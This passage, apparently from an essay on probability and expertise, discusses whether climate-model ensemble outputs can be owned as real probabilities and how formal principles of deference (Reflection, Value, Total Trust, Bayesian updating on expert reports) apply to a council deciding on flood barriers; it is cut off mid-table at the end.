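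They also argue that no single scientist can own a large climate simulator, though such judgements often rest on one. A simulator may have more than a hundred uncertain settings. For each experiment, scientists surround its well-tested core with scripts that they often use only once and seldom document. They can easily load the wrong file or extract the wrong summary from the output, and tracing such a mistake can take weeks. But a scientist can own a small model of a few broad features of the climate, and the judgements he draws from it, because he can write it himself, check every line, and run it for millions of simulated years.

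For large simulators, Rougier and Crucifix propose an ensemble designed to explore uncertainty. Comparing four policies under three scenarios, with 100 versions of the simulator running over the 90 years to 2100, would take 4 × 3 × 100 × 90, or 108,000, simulated years. They allow 120,000 to give the simulations time to settle. The leading simulators of 2012 ran about 100 simulated years a month, so one research centre would have needed about a century. Several centres working together might have needed a decade.

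### Whether a group can own a judgement

Many people wrote and reviewed the IPCC's reports, and that may be a better reason to trust them than one scientist's signature. This is an objection to requiring a single owner. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a certain mistake, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A scientist working alone would need to be extremely careful to match that. Reviewers who trained on the same models will tend to miss the same mistakes, so the true advantage is smaller, but it probably doesn't disappear.

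Rougier and Crucifix's own advice supports the objection. They want experts to form their probabilities in a carefully run group session lasting several days, in which other scientists expose each expert's unstated assumptions. They imagine a scientist who ends such a session with a 95% range of 0.5 to 2.75 metres for the rise in the estuary, which is wider than his initial range because he had overlooked some uncertainties. The other scientists deserve the credit for making his signature worth more.

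It is less clear whether the group itself can own a probability. Parker and Risbey note that experts who pool their knowledge may still disagree after open-minded discussion. They leave open whether there is such a thing as the group's uncertainty in that case. Parker suggests that groups may need a somewhat different notion of ownership.

Dividing the work among specialists does not obviously help. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, describe one interpretation of a climate model as a combination of modules and parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate. A specialist in ice sheets might own the ice-sheet module, and a specialist in clouds the cloud formulas. But the effect of one choice on the model's results often depends on choices that other people made earlier or later, sometimes decades apart, so each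 specialist could own a part without anyone owning the result.

A group can own a coarse statement more easily than an exact one. Suppose three authors think that warming will fall within a certain range, with credences of 70%, 80% and 95%. They cannot all sincerely sign an exact figure, but each can sign the IPCC's "likely", and they can jointly commit to defending it. That would meet the demand for a judgement that people hold and will answer for, although no single author speaks for the rest.

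Rougier and Crucifix therefore seem to go too far when they say that no one owns the panel's judgements. When its authors called a 90% range from the models merely "likely", they made a judgement about the world that departed from the models' numbers. But they did not explain that judgement well enough. Parker and Risbey point out that readers often could not tell which uncertainties such changes were meant to cover, or why the authors went down to "likely" and not further, to "more likely than not". A clear account of the reasoning would do much to fix this, without requiring any one person to sign for the judgement.

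### Why a share of model runs is not a probability of a flood

The engineers chose the settings for the council's runs, so the runs are not a random sample of possible futures, and the share that show a flood is not necessarily a reasonable estimate of its probability. Climate scientists often have even less control, because they must use whatever models exist. Rougier and Crucifix compare this to surveying the next hundred people who walk past a lamp-post, when a carefully chosen hundred would reveal far more about the population.

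Katzav, Thompson and colleagues explain in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* why ensembles of this kind mislead systematically. Each research centre builds the best model it can, so the models are all best guesses. Their shared faults make the results cluster in the wrong place, and they cover too few extreme outcomes. The paper also gives a simpler case, in which a forecaster runs a weather model five times and no run shows rain at a certain place ten days ahead. If she reports a 0% chance of rain, the organiser of an outdoor event may make no plans for rain, although everyone in forecasting knows that forecasts so far ahead are unreliable.

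Adding more runs would not solve the problem. The council's engineers varied the rainfall, soil and tides, but used the same equations in every run. If those equations do not allow for a tree jammed under the town bridge, no settings will produce the flood it would cause.

In *Escape from model-land*, Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith (2019) distinguish errors in a model's starting conditions from errors in its structure. In the "butterfly effect", a tiny error in the starting conditions grows into a large error in the forecast. Forecasters can deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points, provided that its equations are right. In what Thompson and Smith call the "hawkmoth effect", slightly wrong equations can in time make the forecast probabilities badly wrong, even if the starting conditions are perfect. If the model has a wrong setting, one can spread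 probabilities over the values it might have had, but it is not at all clear how to do this for all the equations that the modellers might have written.

### Model-land and the ways out of it

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world in which people test models only against other models and treat the frequencies of simulated events as real probabilities. Only events that the models can simulate can happen there. Before the 2007–8 financial crisis, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector. Thompson and Smith suggest that a banking collapse may well have been impossible in the world of those models.

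Thompson and Smith describe two ways out. One applies to "weather-like" tasks, in which forecasters can repeatedly compare predictions with events that they did not use to build the model. A forecasting system that runs every six hours for five years produces about 7,300 forecasts, from which its users can learn how well it does in different seasons and how far ahead it is still better than the historical average. Thompson and Smith apply this in their work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that takes 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, they concluded that forecasts were reliable several days ahead, which gave the charities time to act. Where they find that forecasts carry no useful information, they advise the charities to decide on other grounds.

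For "climate-like" tasks there may be only one forecast, and the result will arrive long after the model is obsolete. Moving from the model's output to a claim about the world then depends on expert judgement about how the two are related, together with a plain statement of the model's limits. Thompson and Smith give the example of the IPCC, which described the models' 90% range as "likely". If "likely" meant a chance of two in three, the IPCC moved about 23 percentage points of probability from inside that range to outside it. Scientists had worked for many thousands of hours to refine the models, and the IPCC judged that the remaining uncertainty was much larger than any this work had removed.

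Their adjustment does not always reach the people who need it. Katzav and colleagues report that scientists who study the effects of climate change typically take their inputs from within the models' range. Their projections may then leave out outcomes beyond that range that the panel had judged possible.

Each exit depends on human judgement. Even when a model has a long record, someone has to decide whether the test was fair and whether the next case resembles the earlier ones. Thompson and Smith argue that even quoting the model's figure unchanged amounts to an implicit judgement that the model's structure is perfect. A councillor who uses the 8% as the probability of a flood therefore relies on a claim about the flood model that the engineers would probably deny.

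### Whether scientists should offer the probabilities at all

Katzav and colleagues' first test of a probability distribution is whether the scientists really believe it. If they attach so many caveats that they do not believe it, the distribution does not represent their uncertainty. The scientists must then ask whether their belief is the one they ought to have, given the evidence.

Katzav and colleagues set out two positions on what follows for climate projections. The first is that scientists should offer a probability distribution only if they have tested it repeatedly against events or can support it with extremely well-confirmed theory. Astronomers predicting the motion of planets may have such theory, which lets them judge how much their simplifications matter. Climate scientists mostly lack both kinds of support for forecasts decades ahead, so they only partly know which outcomes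 are possible, let alone how likely each one is. Any single distribution would contain limits and weights that they knew were arbitrary. On this view, they should express what they know in another way, such as a list of outcomes that the evidence does not rule out.

The second position allows experts to offer a distribution as the best they can do with probabilities, as long as they say that it is unreliable to an unknown degree. The distribution should reflect the range of opinion among experts, not just the majority view. The experts also have to decide how the ensemble relates to the world. They might judge that it is perfect once they have corrected a known bias, that its range will contain the true value with a certain probability, or that it is no guide to probability at all.

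Katzav and colleagues prefer the first position. Their argument is persuasive for something like regional rainfall, because the models have known faults in how they represent clouds and ocean currents, and nobody can say how far those faults affect the forecast. It is less persuasive for global average temperature. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues showed in 2020 that models from as early as the 1970s had predicted fairly well how much warming would follow a given rise in greenhouse gases. Such tests are few, as Katzav and colleagues note, and future conditions may differ from past ones. But a limited record can justify a rough probability, even if not an exact one.

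Critics of ensembles often argue that climate models share so many assumptions that their agreement proves little about the future. The philosopher Corey Dethier replies that the fault then lies in relying on agreement, not in the models, so there should be better ways to use them. For example, nine models in ten may predict drier summers only because they share a faulty cloud formula. A scientist may learn more by replacing the formula and seeing how much the predictions change.

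A defender can add that scientists often use the probabilities from an ensemble as evidence, or as one step in a longer calculation, without offering them as the final forecast. For example, to work out whether greenhouse gases caused an observed change, scientists need some estimate of how far the models might be wrong, and the spread among the models provides one. They don't have to believe that the spread measures the full uncertainty. If they allow for its faults later in the calculation, they can own the conclusion without owning every number used to reach it.

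This is a good defence of treating ensemble results as probabilities within an argument. It does not support a council that bases its vote directly on the share of runs, because in that case nobody has made any allowances.

### From 8% to 11.6%

The engineer in charge of the flood model could turn its 8% into her own judgement by asking how far she trusts the model and what she would expect if it failed. Suppose she is 70% confident that the model represents the river well enough for the share of runs to serve as the probability of a flood. If it does not, she thinks the probability is 20%, because the river has surprised people before and new building upstream has changed how it behaves.

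A flood could happen with the model being adequate or with it being inadequate. These two cases cannot both occur, so she can add their probabilities:

P(flood) = 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.056 + 0.060 = 0.116

Her probability of a flood is therefore 11.6%. Slightly more than half of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong.

The 70% and the 20% did not come from any model. The flood model cannot be used to estimate its own adequacy, because every run assumes that its equations are correct, and its runs give no information about a river that does not follow those equations. The 8% gives equal weight to each of the 100 runs, and that weighting did not come from the model either.

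Her result depends on the first two inputs as follows:

| Confidence in the model | If it fails, flood probability is 2% | If it fails, flood probability is 10% | If it fails, flood probability is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 6.2% | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Only one entry in the table is below the council's 5% threshold. If the engineer is more than 62.5% confident in the model, the council should raise the barriers even if she thinks a flood is impossible when the model fails, because 0.625 × 8% is 5%. She and a colleague could therefore disagree about the 20% without affecting the decision.

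The argument would matter if the possible loss were £10m, which would raise the threshold to 10%. Waiting would then be better at the model's 8%, with an expected loss of £0.8m, but the barriers would be better at the engineer's 11.6%, with an expected loss of £1.16m. At 70% confidence in the model, the barriers would be better only if the probability of a flood when the model fails were above about 14.7%. The council would be spending £1m because of the engineer's own estimate of that probability.

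She should therefore be able to defend it. For the 70%, she could test the model on rivers and winters that her team did not use to build it. For the 20%, she could look at how often similar towns have flooded over similar periods. Parker and Risbey list conditions that make surprises more likely, including a complicated system, limited knowledge of it, a history of surprises, and changed circumstances. The river seems to meet all of these, which counts against a confidence of 95% but gives little reason to choose 70% over other lower figures.

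Parker and Risbey doubt that anyone is often justified in giving the risk of surprise an exact probability. The engineer might put her confidence in the model anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the probability of a flood if the model fails anywhere from 10% to 30%. Her overall probability of a flood would then range from 8.4% to 16.8%. If her beliefs are no more precise than that, the range reports them more faithfully than 11.6% does, and with £20m at stake the barriers are the better choice at every probability within it. Someone who held the first of Katzav and colleagues' positions might object even to the range, since its ends also rest on guesses about what happens when the model fails.

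Calculating the 11.6% doesn't by itself make it the engineer's own probability. If she entered 70% and 20% only to fill in a form, she has produced another output that nobody believes. She can check whether she believes the result by considering a ticket that costs 11p and pays £1 if the river floods. If the ticket seems to her a bargain or a waste of money, at least one of her inputs isn't what she really thinks, and she should correct it before she signs.

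## When it is rational to let an expert's probabilities decide

Suppose the hydrologist signs her estimate of a 10% chance of a flood, while the councillor's own credence is still 2%. Philosophers who study deference ask when the councillor may rationally let the hydrologist's figure determine her own. They answer by describing how a decision-maker's probabilities must relate to an expert's.

In this theory, an expert need not be a specialist or even a person. Pettigrew and Titelbaum, in *Deference Done Right* (2014), list highly rational agents, objective chances, a person's own future credences and evidential probabilities among the experts one might defer to. "The expert's probabilities" is a description, like "the winner of the next election", so the decider can reason about those probabilities before she knows what they are.

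### Reflection and the expert who doubts herself

The simplest principle is Reflection. Let *c* be the decider's credences, *E* the expert's probabilities, whatever they are, and *r* one set of probabilities that *E* might turn out to be. Then for every claim A:

c(A | E = r) = r(A)

The decider's probabilities are *r* on the supposition that the expert's are *r*. Adam Elga describes this attitude to his local weather forecaster in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Given that her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too. Reflection also constrains what a decider thinks before she hears the forecast. If the councillor expects the hydrologist to say either 2% or 10%, and thinks these equally likely, her own credence must be 6%.

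Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why Reflection fails for "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones worthy of deference. Suppose the councillor wants to follow the better informed of two hydrologists, Anna and Ben, who hold different probabilities. She does not know which of them is better informed, and Anna is only 70% confident that she herself is. If the councillor supposes that Anna is better informed, Reflection requires her to adopt all of Anna's probabilities, including the 70%. But under that supposition she must be 100% confident that Anna is better informed, so she cannot satisfy Reflection.

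So nobody who thinks the expert might be modest can satisfy Reflection. This is a serious defect in Reflection, because a specialist who sometimes wonders whether a colleague knows better can still be fit to advise a council.

### New Reflection and the adviser who is always wrong

Ned Hall, David Lewis and Elga defended a repair, now known as New Reflection:

c(A | E = r) = r(A | E = r)

The decider now adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning that *r* is the expert's set of probabilities. If Anna learned that she was the better informed hydrologist, she would be 100% confident that she was, so the contradiction disappears.

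Dorst and colleagues agree that anyone who defers must satisfy New Reflection, but they show that a person can satisfy it without deferring. Suppose the councillor is 50% confident of a flood and has an adviser who always gives the truth a probability of 20%. His credence in a flood is then 20% if a flood is coming and 80% if not. Both of them know this pattern, but the adviser is unsure which of the two credences is his. If either of them learned that it was 20%, they would conclude that a flood was coming. Because they agree in this way, the councillor satisfies New Reflection, even though she knows that the adviser's credence always favours the wrong answer.

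The principle constrains only what the adviser would think after learning something new. If the councillor leaves a decision to the adviser, he will use the credence he has now.

### Value: letting the expert's probabilities choose

Suppose the councillor must bet on whether the river will flood. She gains 1 unit of utility if she bets correctly and loses 1 if she doesn't. If she thinks a flood is 50% likely, either bet has an expected utility of 0.

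If a flood is coming, the adviser's credence in it is 20%. On his probabilities, betting on a flood is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.6, and betting against it is worth 0.6, so he bets against it and loses 1. If no flood is coming, he bets on one and also loses 1. The councillor therefore expects −1 from using the adviser's probabilities.

Suppose the councillor instead has an adviser who assigns a 90% probability to a flood if one is coming and an 80% probability to no flood if one isn't. This adviser is also modest but always bets correctly, so the councillor expects a payoff of 1.

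| Adviser | What will happen | Credence in a flood | Bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Flood | 20% | No flood | −1 |
| Misleading | No flood | 80% | Flood | −1 |
| Helpful | Flood | 90% | Flood | 1 |
| Helpful | No flood | 20% | No flood | 1 |

Dorst and colleagues base their account of deference on this comparison. Their condition, Value, requires that for every decision the decider might face, she expects at least as much utility from choosing by the expert's probabilities as from any option she could pick herself. The helpful adviser meets this condition because that adviser's probabilities are closer to the truth than 50% whatever happens.

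A decider cannot tell whether to let an expert's probabilities decide just by checking whether her own credence equals the average credence she expects the expert to have. That test would be quicker, but it would accept the misleading adviser, whose credence in a flood the councillor expects to average 50%, the same as hers. It would also reject the helpful adviser, whose credence she expects to average 55%.

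A decider who will act on probabilities that fail Value can also be made to lose money whatever happens. Before the councillor consults the misleading adviser, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays 1.5 if the river floods and costs her 0.5 if it doesn't. She is 50-50, so she accepts. After she adopts the adviser's credence, the bookmaker offers a second bet that costs her 2 if the river floods and pays 2 if it doesn't. If a flood is coming, she now gives it 20% and accepts, so she wins 1.5 on the first bet and loses 2 on the second, a net loss of 0.5. If no flood is coming, she gives it 80% and declines, so she loses 0.5 on the first bet. Dorst and colleagues prove that such a pair of offers exists exactly when Value fails.

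### Total Trust: following the expert's estimates

A decider can't go through every possible decision one by one, so it would help to have a condition on the probabilities themselves. Total Trust is such a condition. It concerns estimates of any quantity, such as the height of the river or the cost of repairs, where a person's estimate is the average of the possible values weighted by her probabilities. For any quantity X and any threshold *t*:

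c's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

Total Trust accommodates modest experts because it sets a minimum for the decider's estimate, not an exact figure. A modest expert may be unsure how high her own estimate is, and learning that it is high should push it further up. The decider can also raise her estimate without matching the expert's exactly. The councillor is 100% confident of a flood given that the helpful adviser's credence in one is at least 90%, which Total Trust allows. But her credence is 0 given that the misleading adviser's is at least 80%, and this violates Total Trust.

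Applying the condition to the probabilities of individual claims is not enough, even if it also covers conditional probabilities. Dorst had conjectured that this broader version would be enough, but he and his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In an illustration using their numbers, a farmer can sign a contract that pays £29,000 in a dry winter and costs £3,000 in a normal one or £13,000 in a wet one.

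| Whose probabilities | Dry | Normal | Wet | Expected gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's, if the winter will be dry | 45% | 10% | 45% | £6,900 |
| Expert's, if it will be normal | 15% | 70% | 15% | £300 |
| Expert's, if it will be wet | 30% | 10% | 60% | £600 |
| Farmer's | 17% | 56% | 27% | −£260 |

On any single claim about the winter, the farmer's probability responds to the expert's as it should. Yet the expert's probabilities always favour signing the contract, while the farmer expects to lose money by signing. Her estimates violate Total Trust, which also applies to the contract's payoff, because she is certain that the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least £300 but her own is negative.

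Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. It is easier to show that Value requires Total Trust. Suppose a surveyor will estimate the sale price of some council land at either £10m or more, or £8m or less. Given that his estimate is at least £10m, a councillor expects the land to sell for only £7m, so Total Trust fails. She must choose between receiving the sale price and receiving a fixed £9m. If she follows the surveyor's probabilities, she will choose the sale price when his estimate is at least £10m and the fixed sum otherwise. If she thinks these cases equally likely, she expects 0.5 × £7m + 0.5 × £9m, or £8m, from following him. She would do better to take the £9m whatever his estimate, so Value fails as well.

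The same construction works wherever Total Trust fails. One picks a fixed sum below the threshold but above both the decider's estimate and any estimate below the threshold that the expert might give. The proof in the other direction is longer. It starts from a decision in which Value fails and uses the payoffs in that decision to construct a quantity for which Total Trust fails.

### Accuracy on every reasonable measure

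Value can also be stated in terms of accuracy instead of decisions. A decider satisfies it exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everyone expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Otherwise, people could improve their expected scores by reporting estimates they don't hold.

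The word "every" is essential. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a decision-maker is 40% confident of a flood. She thinks there is an even chance that the expert will say 90%, in which case she would put the probability at 80%. Otherwise the expert will say 40%, and there will be no flood. She expects a Brier score of 0.24 from her own probability and 0.165 from the expert's. But suppose a ticket costs 85p and pays £1 if there is a flood. If the expert says 90% and she acts on that probability, she will buy the ticket, even though she expects to lose 5p on it.

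Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, decision-makers can expect an expert to be more accurate than they are and still have good reason not to base the decision on the expert's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues think the intuitive link between accuracy and good decisions is some reason to accept many measures of accuracy.

### Whose utilities and whose probabilities

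Both options that Value compares use the *decider's* utilities. Dorst and colleagues describe Value as a preference to give the expert power of attorney, but a real attorney might act on different priorities. If the hydrologist thought a flood 4% likely and put its cost at £40m, she would vote for the £1m barriers. With the council's figure of £20m, waiting would be the better choice at the same probability. A councillor can therefore trust the hydrologist's probabilities completely without wanting to give her the vote.

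The expectations in Value are also the decider's own. A gullible councillor who mistakes the misleading adviser for the helpful one satisfies Value and loses every bet. The condition describes what it is to defer, given her beliefs about the adviser, but is not a test of whether those beliefs are any good.

In return, the decider may need to know less about the river. Dorst and colleagues prove that Value holds exactly when two conditions are met. First, the decider's probabilities must be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities the expert might have. Second, each of those sets must be a weighted average of the other possible sets and what the expert would think on learning that this set was the one the expert actually had. When a flood is coming, the helpful adviser's 90% meets the second condition because it is seven-eighths of 100%, which the adviser would think on learning this,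 plus one-eighth of 20%, the other probability the adviser might have. The misleading adviser's 20% fails because no average of 100% and 80% is that low.

A councillor whose credence in a flood is anywhere from 20% to 90% should use the helpful adviser's number, so she doesn't need to decide between 30% and 70% first. This doesn't hold for a councillor whose credence is 2%. The adviser's credence will be at least 20% whatever happens, so the adviser would always recommend buying a 10p ticket that pays £1 in a flood, and she would expect to lose 8p on each ticket.

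If she trusts the adviser, she therefore still needs probabilities of her own, but about the adviser rather than the river. She could ask a colleague how reliable the adviser is, but then she would need a view of the colleague, so at some point she has to rely on her own judgement. That partly supports the claim that a probability must have an owner. But the judgement she needs is about the source, and the formal theory does not require the source to believe anything, since it counts objective chances as experts.

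The councillor who believes 2% but plans on the official 10% because her post requires it does not defer in this sense. Once she knows the forecast is exactly 10%, Value would require her credence to be 10% too. She may have a good reason to use the official number, but she can't be using it because she expects it to lead to better decisions than her own number would.

### Deference on one question

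Most deference is local, meaning that it covers only some questions. Few people who trust a forecaster about the weather would also let her choose their career. One can restrict each principle to the questions on which the expert is trusted. Local Value, for instance, covers only decisions whose results depend on the answers to those questions.

The essay *Local Trust*, an informal presentation of these ideas, describes a forecaster called Alice who always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Spread over 60 days, a listener's expectations about her look like this:

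| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 25% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Before hearing Alice's forecast, the listener has a credence in rain of 24/60, or 40%. On learning that her forecast is exactly 75%, the listener moves to 70%, which violates Reflection. But it rains on 18 of the 24 days when she forecasts at least 75%, so Total Trust holds at that threshold, as it does at the others.

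Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 72p each day. A listener who used the 40% probability would never buy one. If he used Alice's probabilities, he would buy one on 24 days, spending £17.28 and winning £18, for a gain of 72p. But he would do better still if he heard each forecast and then thought for himself, because he would buy only on the four days when rain is certain and gain £1.12.

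This does not depend on modesty, since Alice may be certain of her own expertise. The two principles differ because a bet on rain alone can't isolate the days when she says exactly 75%. If a ticket is cheap enough for her to buy on those days, she will also buy it on the days when she says 100%, and her success on the 100% days makes up for her overconfidence on the others. If a 72p ticket were valid only when Alice said 75%, her probabilities would favour buying it, but the listener would expect to lose 2p. Only global Value covers that ticket. So for an expert who is certain of her own expertise, global Value and Reflection coincide, though the local versions may not.

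The theory of local deference is less complete than the global one. Dorst and colleagues proved that totally trusting someone's estimates of one quantity is equivalent to expecting those estimates to be more accurate than one's own. They conjectured, but did not prove, that local Total Trust always guarantees local Value.

### Where the equivalences stop

The proof that Value and Total Trust coincide assumes finitely many possibilities. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) gives an example without that assumption in which Total Trust holds but Value fails. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If the true number of flips is *i*, the expert learns only that it is at least *i*. For each possible number of flips *i*, gamble *i* pays 2^i if the coin takes more than *i* flips, and nothing otherwise. When the true number is *i*, the expert's probabilities permit choosing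 gamble *i*, which then pays nothing. Value fails because the decider could instead pick any one of the gambles in advance and have a positive expected payoff.

This example needs unlimited payoffs and infinitely many options, and Weatherson accepts that readers may object to both. In another of his cases, payoffs are bounded and Value holds but Total Trust fails, though only because of an outcome with probability zero. A council choosing between two options with a maximum loss of £20m need not worry much about either example. Still, hydrologists usually treat river height as continuous, which allows infinitely many possible heights, and Weatherson argues that an infinite model can be the better idealisation of a finite person, just as it is simpler to model someone as thinking of a circle than of a polygon with a thousand sides.

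A more practical gap concerns people whose credences are ranges. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) discusses a puzzle in which you know that a coin is fair but have no idea whether some claim is true, so your credence in the claim covers everything between 0 and 1. Jack, who knows whether the claim is true, covers the coin's faces. He writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side, then tosses the coin in front of you. If "true" is showing, the coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your credence in heads therefore spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, and the same happens if "false" is showing.

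Before the toss, you would gladly have taken a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails, but afterwards you might turn it down. Some decision rules for imprecise credences therefore allow you to pay a small sum not to see the toss. Molinari proposes two versions of Total Trust for sets of probabilities and shows that, on both, people with imprecise credences do defer to their better informed selves, even though paying to avoid the information seems to show that they don't value those selves' opinions. Such people can therefore defer to better informed opinions without preferring to let those opinions decide. This matters to the engineer whose honest probability of a flood was a range from 8.4% to 16.8%.

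Total Trust also raises a difficulty about physical probability. Levinstein and Spencer (2025), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, argue that we should trust objective chances in a sense weaker than Reflection but stronger than New Reflection. They prove that this conflicts with Humean Supervenience, the doctrine that everything, including the chances, depends on the arrangement of particular local facts. Anyone who accepts it must therefore explain why chances deserve less trust than we might expect.

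### Knowing more and reasoning better

*Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (Hall 2004) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to someone: they have more information than the decision-maker (a database expert), or they are better at judging what the information supports (an analyst expert). For the councillor, a hydrologist who has read the gauges upstream is a database expert, while one who has seen only the council's own records but understands them better is an analyst expert.

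The difference matters when the decider knows something that the expert doesn't. Suppose the councillor has just seen a tree jammed under the town bridge. She should adopt the probability the analyst would give on learning about the tree, not the 10% the analyst gave without knowing about it. Hall held that objective chance is an analyst in this sense. New Reflection has the same structure, since the decider adopts the expert's probability conditional on a piece of information.

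All these principles require the decider to already have probabilities for what the expert might say. Roussos considers that unrealistic for policymakers, who are often novices in the field. He instead treats deference as a rule for revising beliefs, in which the expert's report directly sets the decider's new credence in the claim and she adjusts her other credences to fit. Suppose the councillor thinks the old mill has a 50% chance of flooding if the river floods, and none otherwise. When the hydrologist says "10%", she can raise her credence in a river flood from 2% to 10%, and her credence that the mill will flood from 1% to 5%, without having had a probability that the hydrologist would say this.

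This approach also works for a report about a danger the councillor had never considered, for which she had no earlier credence to update. But it applies only after she has decided that the hydrologist deserves deference, so she still needs some judgement of the hydrologist, even if she never expresses it as a probability.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the councillor thinks a flood is unlikely because the river has stayed low for years and the banks look sound. If she defers to the hydrologist, she might set those reasons aside or weigh them together with the hydrologist's opinion.

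The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the orders of a legitimate authority replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. An authority is legitimate, roughly, if the person does better by following it than by trying to act on those reasons herself. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for and against believing it, rather than just being added to them.

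The case for replacement is partly arithmetical. Suppose the hydrologist is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the councillor overrules her in the ten cases where the councillor's own reasons seem strongest. If the councillor is right in three of those ten, the council gains three correct decisions and loses seven, so it is right in 86 cases. If the councillor can't tell in advance which three she will get right, she should stop overruling the hydrologist.

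Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has replaced all her own reasons with an authority's judgement has nothing left with which to recognise an outrageous claim. Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony as evidence, along with everything else we know. A defender of replacement can answer that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop regarding its author as an authority. But people need their own knowledge of the subject to see that the claim is outrageous, so the replacement can't be total.

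The formal theory helps show where the disagreement lies. If a decider reflects an expert on a question, she thinks that her own earlier view is no longer informative once she knows the expert's probability, and she loses nothing by replacing it with the expert's. If she only trusts the expert, as the listener trusts Alice, her own view is still relevant. In *Local Trust*, for example, a patient hears that a treatment has a 70% chance of working and combines this with what he knows of his own medical history.

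But the listener gains from thinking for himself only if he knows that Alice's 75% means 70%. Someone who merely suspects her of overconfidence may correct her on the wrong days, and Raz's argument then applies to him. The councillor is probably in that position with her general impressions of the river, which the hydrologist has very likely already considered. But the hydrologist hasn't seen the tree under the bridge, so the councillor's best course is to tell her about it and ask for a new number.

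## Treating an expert's number as evidence

The councillor can treat the hydrologist's 10% as evidence and update her own credence by Bayes' rule, rather than adopt the 10% itself. The forecast then works like a reading on a river gauge. Someone who knows what the gauge usually shows before floods and in ordinary winters can learn a lot from a reading, even though a gauge has no opinions to adopt.

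### The expert as an experiment

The decision theorist Peter Morris developed this approach in two papers, published in 1974 and 1977. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, explains that Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The decider does not know the expert's answer beforehand, just as an experimenter does not know the result. The hydrologist's "10%" sums up what she knows about the river, but the councillor treats it as a fact about the hydrologist, from which she may infer something about the river.

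To draw that inference, the councillor needs a model of the hydrologist. She estimates how probable it is that the hydrologist would say "10%" if the river were going to flood, and how probable it is if the river were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio she needs for Bayes' rule, so that ratio is as much her own as her prior odds are. If she thinks the hydrologist is highly competent, she will consider the report much more probable before a flood than otherwise, and her credence will rise substantially. If she thinks the hydrologist is guessing, she will consider the report equally probable in both cases and stay at 2%.

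Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown wrote in 1979 that the probability of an essentially unique event can rest only on personal judgement. The councillor therefore cannot look up the correct weight to give a forecast about this river in these years.

The statistician Simon French uses the term "expert problem" for the situation in which one person with one well-defined choice consults experts, so it is clear whose probabilities Bayes' rule should update. *Expert judgment* distinguishes this from the group decision problem, in which several people must decide together, and from the textbook problem, in which experts record what they know for decisions that nobody has yet defined. A climate assessment for the world's governments looks like a textbook problem.

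### One forecast and two decisions

The councillor starts with odds of 1 to 49 that a flood is coming. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the hydrologist would say "10%" if a flood were coming, and a 10% chance if not. That forecast is six times as likely if a flood is coming, so her new odds are 6 to 49, a probability of 6/55, or about 10.9%. The expected loss from waiting is now about £2.2m, so she votes for the £1m barriers.

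A colleague also starts at 2%, but regards the hydrologist as an alarmist who would say "10%" with probability 60% before a flood and 40% otherwise. He therefore thinks the report is only 1.5 times as likely before a flood as otherwise. His odds become 1.5 to 49, a probability of about 3%, and his expected loss from waiting is about £0.6m, so he votes to wait. The two councillors began with the same credence, heard the same forecast and broke no rule of probability, and they differ only in how reliable they think the hydrologist is.

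The first councillor ends up more worried than the hydrologist. This can be reasonable when each has evidence that the other lacks, though it would make no sense if she were averaging their two opinions. Suppose the councillor had started at 5% because she had seen the tree jammed under the bridge, which the hydrologist knew nothing about. She would be right to combine this evidence with the hydrologist's, which would move her odds from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24%.

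She would be wrong to do so if their grounds were the same. French raised the case of the perfect yes-man, who repeats the decision-maker's opinion. If the hydrologist would have echoed whatever the councillor said, the report is as probable without a flood as with one, and she should not change her probability. She therefore has to assess the likelihoods given what she already knew. If both have mainly studied the same council records, she should give the report less weight than the hydrologist's competence suggests.

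### When updating ends in adoption

The councillor arrives at exactly 10% if she thinks the report 49/9, or about 5.4, times likelier before a flood. To end up with the hydrologist's number whatever it is, she needs a matching ratio for every possible forecast. Suppose she expects the following over 900 winters like this one:

| Hydrologist's forecast | Winters | Winters with a flood | Share with a flood |
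|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1% |

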